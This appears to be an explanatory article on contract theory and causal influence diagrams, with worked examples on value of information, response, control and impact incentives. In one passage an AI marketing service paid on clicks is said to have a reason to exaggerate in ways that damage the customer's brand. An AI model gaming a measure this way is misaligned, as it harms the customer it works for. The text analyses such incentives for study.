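The contract becomes more expensive as the bill becomes a less reliable sign of the thermostat setting. Suppose the bill is either €20 or €140, and the low bill has probability 2/3 at 20°C and 1/3 at 23°C. The average bills are still €60 and €100, but the landlord now has to pay €60 after a low bill, or €40 on average, which is all she saves on gas.

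The tenant acts on their beliefs about the bill, which may be wrong. In the original example, suppose the tenant thinks the windows are so draughty that 20°C gives only an even chance of a low bill. The landlord would have to promise €60, and she would pay €50 on average because the true probability is still 5/6. Showing the tenant last winter's bills could save the landlord €25 a month. A tenant who overestimates the effect is cheaper to persuade. If they think 20°C guarantees a low bill, €24 is enough, and the landlord pays only €20 on average. But this tenant would actually be €4 a month better off at 23°C, so the contract may stop working once they have seen a few bills.

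### Why the best contract can be fragile

Dütting and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal. The agent can do nothing, which always gives 0. Moderate effort costs it 1 and gives 1 or 7 with equal probability. High effort costs it 2 and gives 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. The best contract pays the agent 3 if the outcome is worth 7 and nothing otherwise. The agent then chooses high effort, and the principal keeps 3.5 on average.

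However, moderate and high effort are equally good for the agent under this contract, since both leave it with 0.5. If high effort really costs 2.01 instead of 2, a difference of half a percent, the agent switches to moderate effort and the principal's average gain falls by more than a quarter, from 3.5 to 2.5.

The best contract can also look strange, because it uses outcomes as evidence of what the agent did. For example, a very low gas bill might mean only that the tenant was away, while a fairly low one is strong evidence of 20°C. The cheapest contract could then pay for the fairly low bill but not the very low one, even though the landlord prefers a very low bill.

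A *linear contract* avoids this by giving the agent a fixed share $\alpha$ of whatever the principal gains, so better outcomes always pay the agent more. In the three-outcome example, the agent needs a share of 1/4 to choose moderate effort and 1/2 to choose high effort. The principal keeps 3 on average either way, compared with 3.5 under the best contract. With only two outcomes, the principal loses nothing by using a linear contract. The landlord's €30 is half of the €60 difference between the two bills, so her best contract is linear.

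In the worst case, the best contract can be $n$ times as good for the principal as the best linear one, where $n$ is the number of actions. This requires the actions to differ enormously in both their costs and their expected results. If the highest expected result is $H$ times the lowest, the ratio between the best contract and the best linear one is at most proportional to $\log H$. The same bound holds if $H$ is instead the ratio of the highest cost to the lowest.

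In return, a linear contract protects the principal against actions it doesn't know about. Suppose the principal knows an action with expected value $v_0$ that costs the agent $e_0$, and the agent prefers some unknown action with expected value $v$. The agent must get at least as much from it, so $\alpha v\ge\alpha v_0-e_0$. The principal therefore keeps at least

$$(1-\alpha)\left(v_0-\frac{e_0}{\alpha}\right).$$

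In the example, high effort has an expected value of 6, so a share of 1/2 guarantees the principal at least 1. The contract that pays 3 for the best outcome guarantees less. If the agent also had a free action that gave 7 with a probability just above 1/6 and 0 otherwise, it would prefer that action to high effort, and the principal would keep only about 0.67. Dütting and colleagues cite Gabriel Carroll's 2015 proof that no contract beats the worst-case guarantee of the best linear one when the principal knows only some of the agent's actions.

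Linear contracts are also easier to learn by trial and error. A principal that sets the share slightly too high loses only slightly more than necessary, while a general contract has many payments to get right at once. Regret is how much less the principal earns over $T$ rounds than it would have with the best fixed contract of the same kind. For linear contracts, the best possible regret is of order $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For general contracts with ten possible outcomes, it is at least of order $T^{11/12}$.

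### Work that nobody measures

Giving the agent a share of the principal's gain works well only if the contract counts everything the principal cares about. The tenant should also air the flat every day to prevent mould, but the gas bill doesn't show whether they do. A reward for low bills may even give them a reason to keep the windows shut.

Economists call this the *multitask problem*, and Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the classic analysis in 1991. When an agent is paid for a measured task, it gives up pay by spending time on an unmeasured one. In their paper on robust reward design, Wu and colleagues give the example of a final exam that determines the whole grade, which may lead students to skip classes and homework and cram the night before.

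Suppose the tenant is happy to spend ten minutes a day looking after the flat and doesn't mind how. At the landlord's request, they spend five minutes on the shutters and radiators and five on airing. Each daily minute on the shutters and radiators saves €4 of gas a month, and each daily minute of airing prevents €6 of damp damage a month. The landlord then offers the tenant a quarter of the gas savings. A daily minute on the shutters and radiators now earns the tenant €1 a month and airing earns nothing, so the tenant spends all ten minutes on the shutters and radiators. Each month, the landlord saves another €20 of gas but pays the tenant €10 and suffers €30 more damp damage, which leaves her €20 worse off than when she paid nothing.

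In this example, a smaller share would do almost as much harm, since even 1% is more than the tenant earns by airing the flat. If the tenant also cared about mould, a small share might shift only a minute or two of their time. The landlord could install a humidity sensor and pay for dry air as well, or have somebody else air the flat. If she can do neither, it may be best not to pay for low bills at all. Holmström and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure part of the job well.

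The problem doesn't arise when the tasks support each other. A tenant who closes the shutters to save gas also makes the flat quieter, so paying for low bills would increase both the savings and the quiet. The problem can occur even when the gas savings are real and the tenant hasn't tampered with the meter.

### Hidden actions over time

A contract that lasts several months can make later payments depend on earlier results. Over two months, the landlord could offer €30 for a low bill in each month, at a total cost of €170. Or she could offer €25 for a low bill in the first month and €30 in the second, but cancel the second offer if the first bill is high.

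The tenant expects a surplus of €5 from the second month if the offer remains. A low first bill is therefore worth €25 + €5 = €30 to them, just enough to make them choose 20°C. The first month costs the landlord €60 + 5/6 × €25 on average, or about €80.83. The second costs her €85 with probability 5/6 and €100 otherwise, or €87.50 on average. Her expected total is €168.33, so the threat saves her €1.67.

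The threat works only if the tenant believes it. After a high first bill, the landlord would do better to make the second offer anyway, because it lowers her expected cost from €100 to €85. A tenant who expects her to do this has less reason to keep the first month cool.

*Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of contract in an MDP with a fixed number of steps. The principal sees which states the agent reaches but not its actions. It commits to all its payment rules in advance, and the agent plans over all the steps. The paper shows that payments based only on the current state and time can be worse for the principal than payments based on the whole history. If the agent can reach the same state by several routes, the principal may want to pay it only for taking the right one.

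Bollini and colleagues prove that finding the best rule that ignores the history is NP-hard, even approximately. Computing a nearly optimal rule that uses the history takes only polynomial time. This is possible even when the number of histories is enormous, because the principal only needs to remember a single number, the *promise*, which is how much the agent can still expect to gain. In the two-month example, the promise is €5 after a low bill and zero after a high one.

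Their algorithm first finds a rule that gives the principal at least the optimal value but leaves the agent with a slight reason to disobey. It then adjusts the payments to remove that reason, which slightly lowers the principal's value. Such threats wouldn't be credible if the principal couldn't commit in advance. Bollini and colleagues note that related work without such threats can use rules that ignore the history.

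### Teams and AI services

Hidden actions cost more to motivate when several agents share one result. Suppose two tenants share a gas meter, and each needs €20 to keep their flat at a cool 20°C. The building's bill is either €100 or €220. The low bill has probability 5/6 if both flats are cool, 1/2 if one is, and 1/6 if neither is. Each tenant's choice changes this probability by only 1/3, so each needs a €60 bonus for a low bill, since a third of €60 is €20.

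| Tenants with a contract | Average gas bill | Average bonuses | Landlord's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €200 | €0 | €200 |
| One | €160 | €30 | €190 |
| Both | €120 | €100 | €220 |

The landlord should make a contract with only one of them. With a separate meter for each flat, paying both tenants would cost her €170 in total, so the second meter would save her €20 a month. In general, each agent's bonus equals its cost divided by how much it raises the chance of success. With a large team, the principal must also choose whom to pay. Dütting and colleagues report that finding the best team is NP-hard even when the agents' contributions add up, although an efficient algorithm can get as close to the best result as the principal likes.

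According to Dütting and colleagues, providers of AI agents now usually charge by subscription or per token (a small piece of text). Suppose a marketing service can run a campaign with a strong model, which costs it €3 and succeeds with probability 0.8, or a weak one, which costs it €1 and succeeds with probability 0.4. The customer can't see which model the service used, so a fixed fee gives the service a reason to use the weak one. If the customer instead pays €5 only when the campaign succeeds, the strong model is just as profitable, since the service keeps €1 on average with either. The customer then pays €4 on average for the strong model instead of the €1 that would cover the weak one, which is worthwhile if a successful campaign is worth more than €7.50.

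The customer still has to decide what counts as success. If the contract measures only clicks, the service has a reason to exaggerate in ways that attract clicks but damage the brand. A linear contract protects the customer against methods the customer hasn't thought of, but only as far as the measure includes what the customer values. Dütting and colleagues also point out that AI agents have vast and changing sets of possible actions, and that the usual assumptions about rationality and commitment may not hold for them.

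## What does an agent have reason to learn and respond to?

Before setting the thermostat, the tenant might check tonight's weather forecast but not the football results. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues show how to predict such differences from a causal influence diagram (CID), often without any numbers. They distinguish between facts that would help an agent if it knew them and facts that change its decision. A fact can be in one group but not the other.

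### The diagram

A CID is a causal graph with three kinds of node. A *decision node*, drawn as a square, is a choice the agent makes. A *utility node*, drawn as a diamond, is a quantity the agent wants to be as high as possible. All other variables are *structure nodes*, drawn as circles. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. The agent maximises the expected sum of its utility nodes.

Arrows into structure and utility nodes mean the same as in any causal graph, but an arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, which means that the agent observes the variable before deciding. Suppose the tenant reads the forecast each evening and then chooses a low or high setting, without knowing whether the night will be cold or mild:

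$$\text{weather}\to\text{forecast}\to\text{thermostat}\to\text{comfort},\qquad \text{weather}\to\text{comfort}.$$

The thermostat is the decision, comfort is the utility, and the forecast is an observation. The weather has no link to the thermostat, so it is *latent* for the tenant, who can only infer it from the forecast.

A diagram with a single decision covers many cases, because the decision can be the choice of a whole policy for an MDP.

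### Adding functions and probabilities

A *structural causal influence model*, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"), combines a CID with the functions and probabilities needed for calculations. Each node has a random input, independent of the others, that stands for everything the graph leaves out. Each structure and utility node also has a function that calculates its value from its random input and the values of the nodes with arrows into it. The decision node has no function until the agent chooses a policy.

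In the flat, a fair coin could determine whether the night is cold or mild. The forecast's random input could be a number from 1 to 5, and the forecast would be wrong only if the number is 5. Comfort is worth 10 to the tenant if the setting suits the weather (high on a cold night, low on a mild one) and 4 otherwise. A tenant who follows the forecast gets 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 on average.

Many SCIMs can share one graph. Everitt and colleagues say that a graph *admits* an incentive if at least one SCIM with that graph has it.

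An *intervention*, written $do(X=x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves the other functions and random inputs unchanged. On a mild night with a correct forecast, the tenant chooses the low setting and gets 10. If an intervention changes the forecast to cold, the weather stays mild, but the tenant chooses the high setting and gets 4. If an intervention changes the weather to cold instead, the forecast also changes to cold, so the tenant chooses the high setting and gets 10.

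These comparisons are about the same night, with all the random inputs $\varepsilon$ held fixed. The agent's usual decision is $D(\varepsilon)$, and its decision after $do(X=x)$ is $D_x(\varepsilon)$. A *soft intervention* replaces a function with another function instead of a constant, as when the weather service improves its forecasts.

### When one variable tells you about another

To find out which observations are useful, one has to know which variables carry information about which. *d-separation* is a way to read this from the graph. It depends on three arrangements of arrows:

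| Arrangement | Example | If you know the middle variable |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | thermostat → gas used → bill | The thermostat tells you nothing more about the bill |
| Fork | tenant's gas use ← weather → neighbour's gas use | One flat's gas use tells you nothing more about the other's |
| Collider | thermostat → gas used ← weather | The thermostat and the weather become related |

In a chain or a fork, the outer variables are related until you know the middle one, but in a collider they become related once you know it. If the tenant ignores the forecast, you can't learn anything about the weather from the thermostat setting. But if you also know that the flat used a lot of gas with the thermostat set low, the night was probably cold. Knowing the gas bill would have a similar effect, because it depends on the gas used.

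A set $Z$ of known variables *blocks* a path if the path contains either of the following:

- a chain or fork whose middle variable is in $Z$
- a collider, where neither the middle variable nor anything downstream of it is in $Z$

A path may run along arrows or against them. If $Z$ blocks every path between $X$ and $Y$, it *d-separates* them. Then, once you know $Z$, you can learn nothing more about $Y$ from $X$, whatever the functions and probabilities are. Otherwise, $X$ and $Y$ are *d-connected* given $Z$, and they are dependent given $Z$ in at least one model with that graph.

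### Value of information

The *value of information* of a variable is how much the agent's best attainable expected utility rises if it can observe the variable before deciding:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal U]\ \text{with the link } X\to D\quad-\quad\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal U]\ \text{without it}.$$

Here $D$ is the decision and $\mathcal U$ is the sum of the utilities. A tenant with no information gets 7 on average, so the forecast is worth 1.8. Knowing the actual weather in advance would give the tenant 10, a gain of 3 for a tenant with no forecast but only 1.2 for one with the forecast.

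The graph alone can show whether a variable could have any value:

1. Add a link from the variable to the decision, if there isn't one already.
2. Check whether the variable is d-connected to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and the agent's other observations.

In symbols, the second step checks whether

$$X\not\perp \mathbf U^D\ \big|\ (\mathbf{Pa}^D\cup\{D\})\setminus\{X\},$$

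where $\mathbf U^D$ is the set of utility nodes downstream of $D$, $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ is the set of observations, and $\not\perp$ means "is d-connected to".

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives a historical example of an added link. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. In 1846, Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope, which in a CID would add a link from Neptune to his decision. A link like this can't be added from a consequence of the decision, because it would create a loop.

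The second step counts only utilities that the decision can affect. If the tenant has bet on a football match, news about the teams helps predict the winnings but doesn't help set the thermostat. The step also treats the decision as known, since otherwise an observation could seem informative just because the agent acts on it. It treats the other observations as known too, because they may make a new one redundant. For example, a tenant who already knew the weather would gain nothing from the forecast.

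A variable can also be useful to an agent because of what else the agent observes. Suppose the tenant relies on an outdoor thermometer that may read too high. The tenant can't infer anything about the weather from the size of the error alone, but can learn more from the reading by knowing the error, because the reading is a collider between the weather and the error. The error therefore has value of information for a tenant who sees the reading.

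### Why the graph can't tell us more

The test is *sound*, meaning that if it finds no connection, the variable has no value of information in any SCIM with that graph. If observing $X$ gives the agent no further information about the utilities it can affect, a decision that is best for one value of $X$ is also best for every other value. The agent can therefore pick one value of $X$ and always act as if it had observed that value. It can do this for all its uninformative observations at once and still have an optimal policy.

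The test is also *complete*, meaning that if it finds a connection, the variable has positive value of information in at least one SCIM with that graph. This is harder to prove, because an observation can predict utility without affecting which decision is best. For example, the tenant might sleep better on quiet nights, whatever the thermostat setting. Noise would then help predict comfort, but wouldn't be a reason to change the setting. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, point out that an earlier attempted proof assumed that any such connection makes an observation valuable.

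A valid proof has to construct a model in which the agent needs the observation. In the simplest case, $X$ is a fair coin, and the agent gets 1 if its decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise. It gets 1 every time if it sees the coin, but only 0.5 on average if it doesn't, so seeing the coin has a value of 0.5.

If the path from $X$ to the utility contains colliders, the agent has to combine several observations. Suppose three fair coins, A, B and C, are flipped, and the agent has to say how C landed. It sees A and learns whether A matches B and whether B matches C, so it can work out C. Without seeing A, the agent would know only how the coins compare, and C would be equally likely to be heads or tails. Everitt and colleagues use this idea to build a suitable model for any graph that passes the test.

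Completeness means that no test based on the graph alone could rule out more variables. A positive result shows only that the variable might be valuable, since it could be worthless in another SCIM with the same graph. The test also doesn't measure how valuable the variable is.

### Response incentives

The tenant never observes the coming night's weather, but the weather affects the forecast and the forecast affects the thermostat. The tenant therefore responds to the weather without seeing it. Formally, a policy *responds* to $X$ if there is some intervention $do(X=x)$ and some set of random inputs $\varepsilon$ for which

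$$D_x(\varepsilon)\ne D(\varepsilon).$$

There is a *response incentive* on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to $X$. The definition says "every" to exclude arbitrary reactions. For example, a tenant who doesn't mind which setting to use could choose based on the colour of the next passing car, but ignoring the cars would be just as good, so there is no response incentive on the colour.

The test for a response incentive also has two steps:

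1. Remove the information link from every observation that fails the value-of-information test.
2. Check whether a directed path still leads from $X$ to the decision.

For example, Carey and colleagues describe a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class, and this number affects attendance, so it has a response incentive. Knowing which students will be ill would also help, but the lecturer can't find out in advance, so illness has value of information but no response incentive. The lecturer also knows the reviews of their latest paper, but these have neither because they are irrelevant to the decision.

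The soundness proof uses the fact that some optimal policy ignores all the uninformative observations. If removing the links from those observations to the decision leaves no path from $X$ to the decision, changing $X$ can't affect the decision under that policy.

To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which a coin comes up +1 or −1, and the agent gets 1 for naming the right number and −1 for naming the wrong one. The agent observes the coin's value multiplied by $X$, where $X$ is 1 unless an intervention changes it. If an intervention sets $X$ to 0, the agent sees only 0, and its average reward can't exceed 0. An optimal policy is always right without this intervention but can't be with it, so the agent's decision must change for at least one outcome of the coin. Yet knowing $X$ in advance would be useless, because without an intervention it is always 1.

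Response incentives depend on the true direction of the arrows. If the arrow from weather to forecast pointed the other way, the graph could represent the same probabilities, and the value-of-information test would give the same results. But no path would lead from the weather to the thermostat, so the graph would wrongly imply that the tenant has no reason to respond to the weather.

### Predicting students' grades

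Everitt and colleagues apply both tests to a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university wants accurate predictions but doesn't want to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school, but not their race. The graph is:

$$\text{race}\to\text{high school}\to\text{education}\to\text{grade}\to\text{accuracy}\leftarrow\text{predicted grade},$$

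with information links from high school and gender to the predicted grade. In this hypothetical group of students, race affects which school they attend, and the school affects the quality of their education. Gender has no effect on grades.

The high school is informative because it affects the grade through education. Gender affects accuracy only through the prediction itself, so it is uninformative and its link to the prediction can be removed. A path from race through high school to the predicted grade remains. The model therefore has a response incentive on race but not on gender, even though it observes gender and not race.

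Suppose there are two schools, North and South, and two equally large racial groups, A and B. In group A, 80% of students attend North, compared with 20% in group B. Students from North average 70 at university and students from South average 60, whatever their race. If the university penalises the square of each error, the best prediction is 70 for an applicant from North and 60 for one from South.

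We need the functions in the SCIM to find out how many predictions would change with the student's race. Suppose each student has a random whole number from 1 to 10. Students in group A attend North if their number is 1 to 8, and students in group B attend North if theirs is 1 or 2. Changing a student's race then changes the school and the prediction for numbers 3 to 8, or 60% of students. If students in group B attended North for the numbers 9 and 10 instead, the same percentage of each group would attend each school, but changing a student's race would change the prediction for every student.

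Learning an applicant's race wouldn't make the predictions more accurate, because race adds no information about the grade beyond what the applicant's school already provides. In this first design, race therefore has a response incentive but no value of information.

Removing the model's access to the high school reverses both results:

| Variable | Value of information with school visible | Response incentive with school visible | Value of information with school hidden | Response incentive with school hidden |
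|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gender | No | No | No | No |
| High school | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

When the school is hidden from the model, the best prediction in the numerical example is 65 for everyone. Race no longer affects the prediction, but the average squared error rises by 25. If the model were given race, it would predict 68 for group A and 62 for group B, and the error would fall by 9.

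The new value of information on race is a concern because the model would use race if it could infer it. Everitt and colleagues note that unexpected correlations between race and the model's other inputs could make this possible. For example, if the university added applicants' postcodes to the inputs and these differed by race, the model could use them in place of race.

These results depend on the graph being right. If race also affected grades in some other way, such as through unequal treatment at the university, race would have value of information even when the agent can observe the school.

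### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed a definition of fairness in 2017 that asks whether a decision would have been different if the person had, for example, been of another race. A policy is *counterfactually fair* with respect to an attribute $A$ if

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(D_{a'}=d\mid \mathbf{pa}^D,a)=\Pr\nolimits_\pi(D=d\mid \mathbf{pa}^D,a)$$

for every decision $d$, every possible set of observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$ and every pair of values $a$ and $a'$. Among people with attribute $a$ and the same observed facts, changing the attribute to $a'$ must leave the probability of each decision unchanged.

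In the first version of the example, a group A student at North is certain to get a prediction of 70. These students have numbers from 1 to 8, but if they were in group B, only those with 1 or 2 would still attend North. Their probability of getting a 70 would then fall from 1 to 1/4, so the predictions are unfair by this definition.

Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if there is a response incentive on it. Without a response incentive, at least one optimal policy is fair, though others may not be. Kusner and colleagues' graphical test checks only whether unfairness is possible, which requires a directed path from the attribute to the decision. In the first design, the model could be unfair about either race or gender, but only unfairness about race is necessary for the best accuracy.

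The proof has to handle policies that choose randomly. Under such a policy, changing an applicant's race might leave the probability of every decision the same but still change the decision that applicant receives. The proof therefore replaces each random choice with a fixed decision that had a positive probability. The new policy is still optimal, and it no longer responds to race.

Designers sometimes want a system to respond. An AI system should respond to its shutdown button, for example, so it would be worrying if the button had no response incentive.

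### Several decisions

Everitt and colleagues' tests apply to agents that make one decision. Van Merwijk and colleagues extend the value-of-information test to agents that make several decisions, each with its own information links. Their diagrams don't assume that the agent remembers anything, so anything it does remember needs an information link, like any other observation.

The graph has to be *soluble*, meaning that the decisions can be ordered so that the agent can find the best rule for each one without knowing the rules it used for earlier ones. The graph is always soluble if the agent remembers all its earlier decisions and observations, and it can be soluble even if the agent forgets some of them.

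The test removes uninformative links one at a time until none are left, because removing one link can make another uninformative. Suppose the tenant reads a horoscope in the evening, sets the thermostat, and sets it again in the morning, remembering both the horoscope and the first setting. The horoscope is useless for the morning decision, so the test removes its link to that decision. Before this removal, the horoscope's link to the evening decision seems informative, because the horoscope might affect comfort through the morning setting. Afterwards it can't, so the evening link is uninformative too.

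The order of removal doesn't affect the result. Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed this procedure in 2000 and proved that an observation has no value if its link disappears. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove the converse for structure nodes, which is that if the link survives, the observation has positive value in some model with that graph. This was the first complete test of its kind for models with several decisions.

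The earlier coin game isn't enough for the proof, because a later decision may make the first one unnecessary. Suppose two colleagues both see a coin, and their team wins if the second correctly names the side showing. The first colleague doesn't need to see the coin.

A version of their solution adds two face-down cards, each equally likely to be red or black. The first colleague chooses which card to show the second, who then names one of the cards and its colour. The team gets one point if the colour is right and another if the named card matches the coin (left for heads, right for tails). If the first colleague sees the coin and shows the matching card, the team always gets 2 points. Without seeing the coin, the first colleague shows the wrong card half the time and the second has to guess a colour, so the team averages at most 1.75. Seeing the coin is therefore worth 0.25 points to the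 first colleague. For longer series of decisions, the proof uses a tree of such tasks.

Van Merwijk and colleagues also apply the test to an AI system that receives a suggested action from a person at each step. The test removes none of the links, so the suggestions may help the system find out what the person wants.

### Cases that remained open

Their result doesn't cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions. If the tenant sets the bedroom thermostat and then the living-room one, with no other information, the test keeps the link between the two decisions because both affect comfort. But remembering the first setting has no value, because the tenant can plan both in advance.

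Remembering a decision can be valuable in graphs that aren't soluble. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which an agent sees how a coin landed and makes a first decision. It then forgets the coin and, in a second decision, has to say which side came up. If it remembers the first decision, it can always be right by having used that decision to record the result. Otherwise it is right half the time, so the memory is worth 0.5.

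A 2020 test by Lee and Bareinboim can show that some observations in such graphs have no value, but nobody had proved that it finds all of them. Carey, Lee and Evans show that one of the test's conditions is necessary. They prove that each observation has value in some model if every decision can affect the outcome, every observation passes the basic connection test, and this condition fails for every observation.

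The proof has to prevent one decision from passing on so much information that a later decision needs nothing else. In the two-card example, suppose the first colleague sees the coin and the colour of the matching card, then sends a message to the second, who has to name a card and its colour correctly. A long message could contain the whole answer. But if the message can only be "red" or "black", the second colleague needs to see the coin to be sure which card it refers to. Otherwise, the team can win at most three times out of four.

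Carey, Lee and Evans leave open whether the remaining conditions of Lee and Bareinboim's test are also necessary. Van Merwijk and colleagues had also left it to future work to extend response incentives to several decisions.

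## What does an agent have reason to influence?

A tenant who wants a comfortable night would gain from milder weather, a better forecast and a warmer flat, but the thermostat affects only the flat's temperature. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues distinguish the variables an agent would like to control from those it has a reason to influence with the decision it actually makes.

### Value of control

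The *value of control* of a variable $X$ is how much the agent's best attainable expected utility rises if it can also choose how $X$ behaves:

$$\max_{\pi,\,g^X}\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal U_{g^X}]\;-\;\max_\pi\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal U].$$

Here $g^X$ is a soft intervention, a new function for $X$ that can depend only on $X$'s random input and the variables with arrows into $X$.

The tenant in the previous section followed a forecast that was right four times out of five, and got 8.8 on average. If they controlled the weather, they could make every night mild, choose the low setting and always get 10, so controlling the weather is worth 1.2. Controlling the forecast is also worth 1.2, because they could make it match the weather every night. A forecast stuck on "cold" would be no use, and the tenant's average would fall to 7.

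The test for value of control again has two steps:

1. Remove the information link from every observation that fails the value-of-information test.
2. Check whether a directed path leads from $X$ to a utility node.

The football results have no value of control for a tenant who only wants to be comfortable, because they could affect comfort only through a link that the first step removes. A neighbour's outdoor thermometer, which the tenant never sees, has value of information because its reading would tell the tenant about the weather. It has no value of control, because changing the reading wouldn't change the weather.

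If there is no path, the agent gains nothing by controlling $X$ in any model with that graph. Whatever function the agent gives $X$, some optimal policy ignores the uninformative observations. Under that policy $X$ can't affect utility, so the agent does equally well by leaving $X$ alone. If there is a path, Everitt and colleagues can construct a model in which controlling $X$ either raises utility directly or gives the agent better information.

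Value of control is a poor guide to behaviour, however, because it ignores what the agent can do. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it could not cause it. They were criticising a 2019 paper in which Everitt and colleagues treated an agent as having an incentive to control every variable worth controlling. Value of control still helps predict what an agent might do if it gained new abilities.

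### Influence through a single variable

A decision usually has several effects, so the analyst needs a way to isolate the effect that passes through $X$. Suppose the tenant can choose 20°C or 23°C. The temperature is worth 6 to them at 20°C and 10 at 23°C, but at the higher setting the pump hums, which costs them 1:

$$\text{thermostat}\to\text{temperature}\to\text{comfort},\qquad \text{thermostat}\to\text{noise}\to\text{comfort}.$$

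The tenant gets 9 at 23°C and 6 at 20°C, so 23°C is optimal. Suppose they choose 23°C, but the temperature takes the value it would have had if they had chosen 20°C. The flat is cool and the pump still hums, so they get 6 − 1 = 5.

This imagined result is a *nested counterfactual*, written $\mathcal U_{X_d}$. It is the utility that would result if the agent kept its actual decision but $X$ took the value $X_d(\varepsilon)$, which it would have if the decision were $d$. Both $X_d(\varepsilon)$ and the utility are calculated with the same random inputs $\varepsilon$. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it in every other way. The agent has a reason to influence $X$ if the first copy affects utility.

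Carey and colleagues define a *control incentive* on $X$ as follows. For every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there must be some set of observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$ with positive probability and some alternative decision $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal U_{X_d}\mid\mathbf{pa}^D]\ \ne\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal U\mid\mathbf{pa}^D].$$

*Agent Incentives* renames this an *instrumental control incentive*, because influencing $X$ is a means of gaining utility. It gives the same inequality but doesn't specify which $d$ it applies to, so the 2020 wording is clearer.

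In the flat, 5 is different from 9, so the tenant has an instrumental control incentive on the temperature. They wouldn't have one if an electric blanket could keep them just as comfortable in a cool flat and made any extra warmth from the radiators worthless. Using the blanket would then be an optimal policy under which the temperature didn't matter, and the definition requires the temperature to matter under every optimal policy. It doesn't have to matter every night, so a tenant who is often away still has the incentive if the temperature matters on the nights they know they will be at home.

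The inequality also holds for effects that the agent would rather avoid. With the temperature from the high setting and the noise from the low one, the tenant would get 10 instead of 9. They therefore have an instrumental control incentive on the noise, even though the noise is not their reason for turning up the heating.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) compares these incentives with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of *intent*, which can tell the two cases apart. In a simple case like this one, an agent intends to influence $X$ if some worse policy would do at least as well as the optimal one when $X$ is guaranteed to turn out as it does under the optimal policy. If the flat were going to be at 23°C anyway, the low setting would give the tenant 10, which is more than the optimal policy's 9, so warming the flat was a reason for their choice. If the pump were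 going to hum anyway, the low setting would give them only 5, so the noise was not a reason.

### The path test and what it leaves open

A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path from the decision to a utility node passes through $X$ or ends there. The test works without first removing any information links, because the graph has no loops and so a path that starts at the agent's only decision can't return to it.

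The soundness proof considers the two ways in which such a path can be missing:

- If no path leads from the decision to $X$, then $X_d(\varepsilon)=X(\varepsilon)$ for every decision $d$. Fixing $X$ at the value it already has changes nothing.
- If no path leads from $X$ to a utility node, fixing $X$ at any value leaves utility the same.

Either way, $\mathcal U_{X_d}(\varepsilon)=\mathcal U(\varepsilon)$ for all random inputs, so the two averages in the definition are equal for every policy and every set of observations, and there is no incentive.

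To prove completeness, Carey and colleagues take any graph with such a path and let the agent choose 0 or 1. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The best choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If $X$ instead took the value it would have had after a choice of 0, the rest of the path would copy that 0 and the utility would be 0.

A path shows only that an incentive is possible. Suppose the graph of the flat stays the same, but any temperature above 18°C is now worth 10 to the tenant and anything colder is worth 2. On one night in 20 the boiler fails and the flat drops to 15°C whatever the setting. The hum still subtracts 1 at the higher setting, so the lower setting, 20°C, is now optimal.

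| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Best setting | 23°C | 20°C |
| Expected utility | 9 | 9.6 |
| With the temperature from the other setting | 5 | 9.6 |
| With the noise from the other setting | 10 | 8.6 |

In the second model, the thermostat still affects the temperature, and the temperature still affects comfort. But the thermostat can't move the temperature across the only threshold that matters to the tenant, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the temperature. The temperature does have value of control, because a tenant who could prevent the cold nights would gain 0.4 on average.

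As with value of information, the graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is. It would look the same if the warmth at 23°C were worth only a tiny fraction of a point more than at 20°C. Carey writes that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it. Graphical tests are most useful to an analyst who knows which variables affect which but not by how much. With plenty of experimental data, the analyst might be able to calculate the effects directly, without the tests.

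### Side effects

The landlord pays the gas bill, so the bill isn't on any path to the tenant's comfort. The tenant therefore has no instrumental control incentive on it. In the first model, every optimal policy still makes the bill higher than it would be at 20°C. Carey introduces the *impact incentive* to cover effects like this as well as deliberate ones.

The definition needs a baseline policy $\pi'$, a way $\delta$ to measure distance, and a threshold $c$. There is an impact incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi$,

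$$\delta\big(X_\pi(\varepsilon),X_{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big)>c$$

for some random inputs $\varepsilon$. If heating always costs €100 a month at 23°C and €60 at 20°C, and the baseline is 20°C, there is an impact incentive on the bill for any threshold below €40. With a baseline of 23°C there would be none. (The thesis restricts the definition to variables that are not downstream of the decision. This must be a misprint, because a decision can't have an impact on them.)

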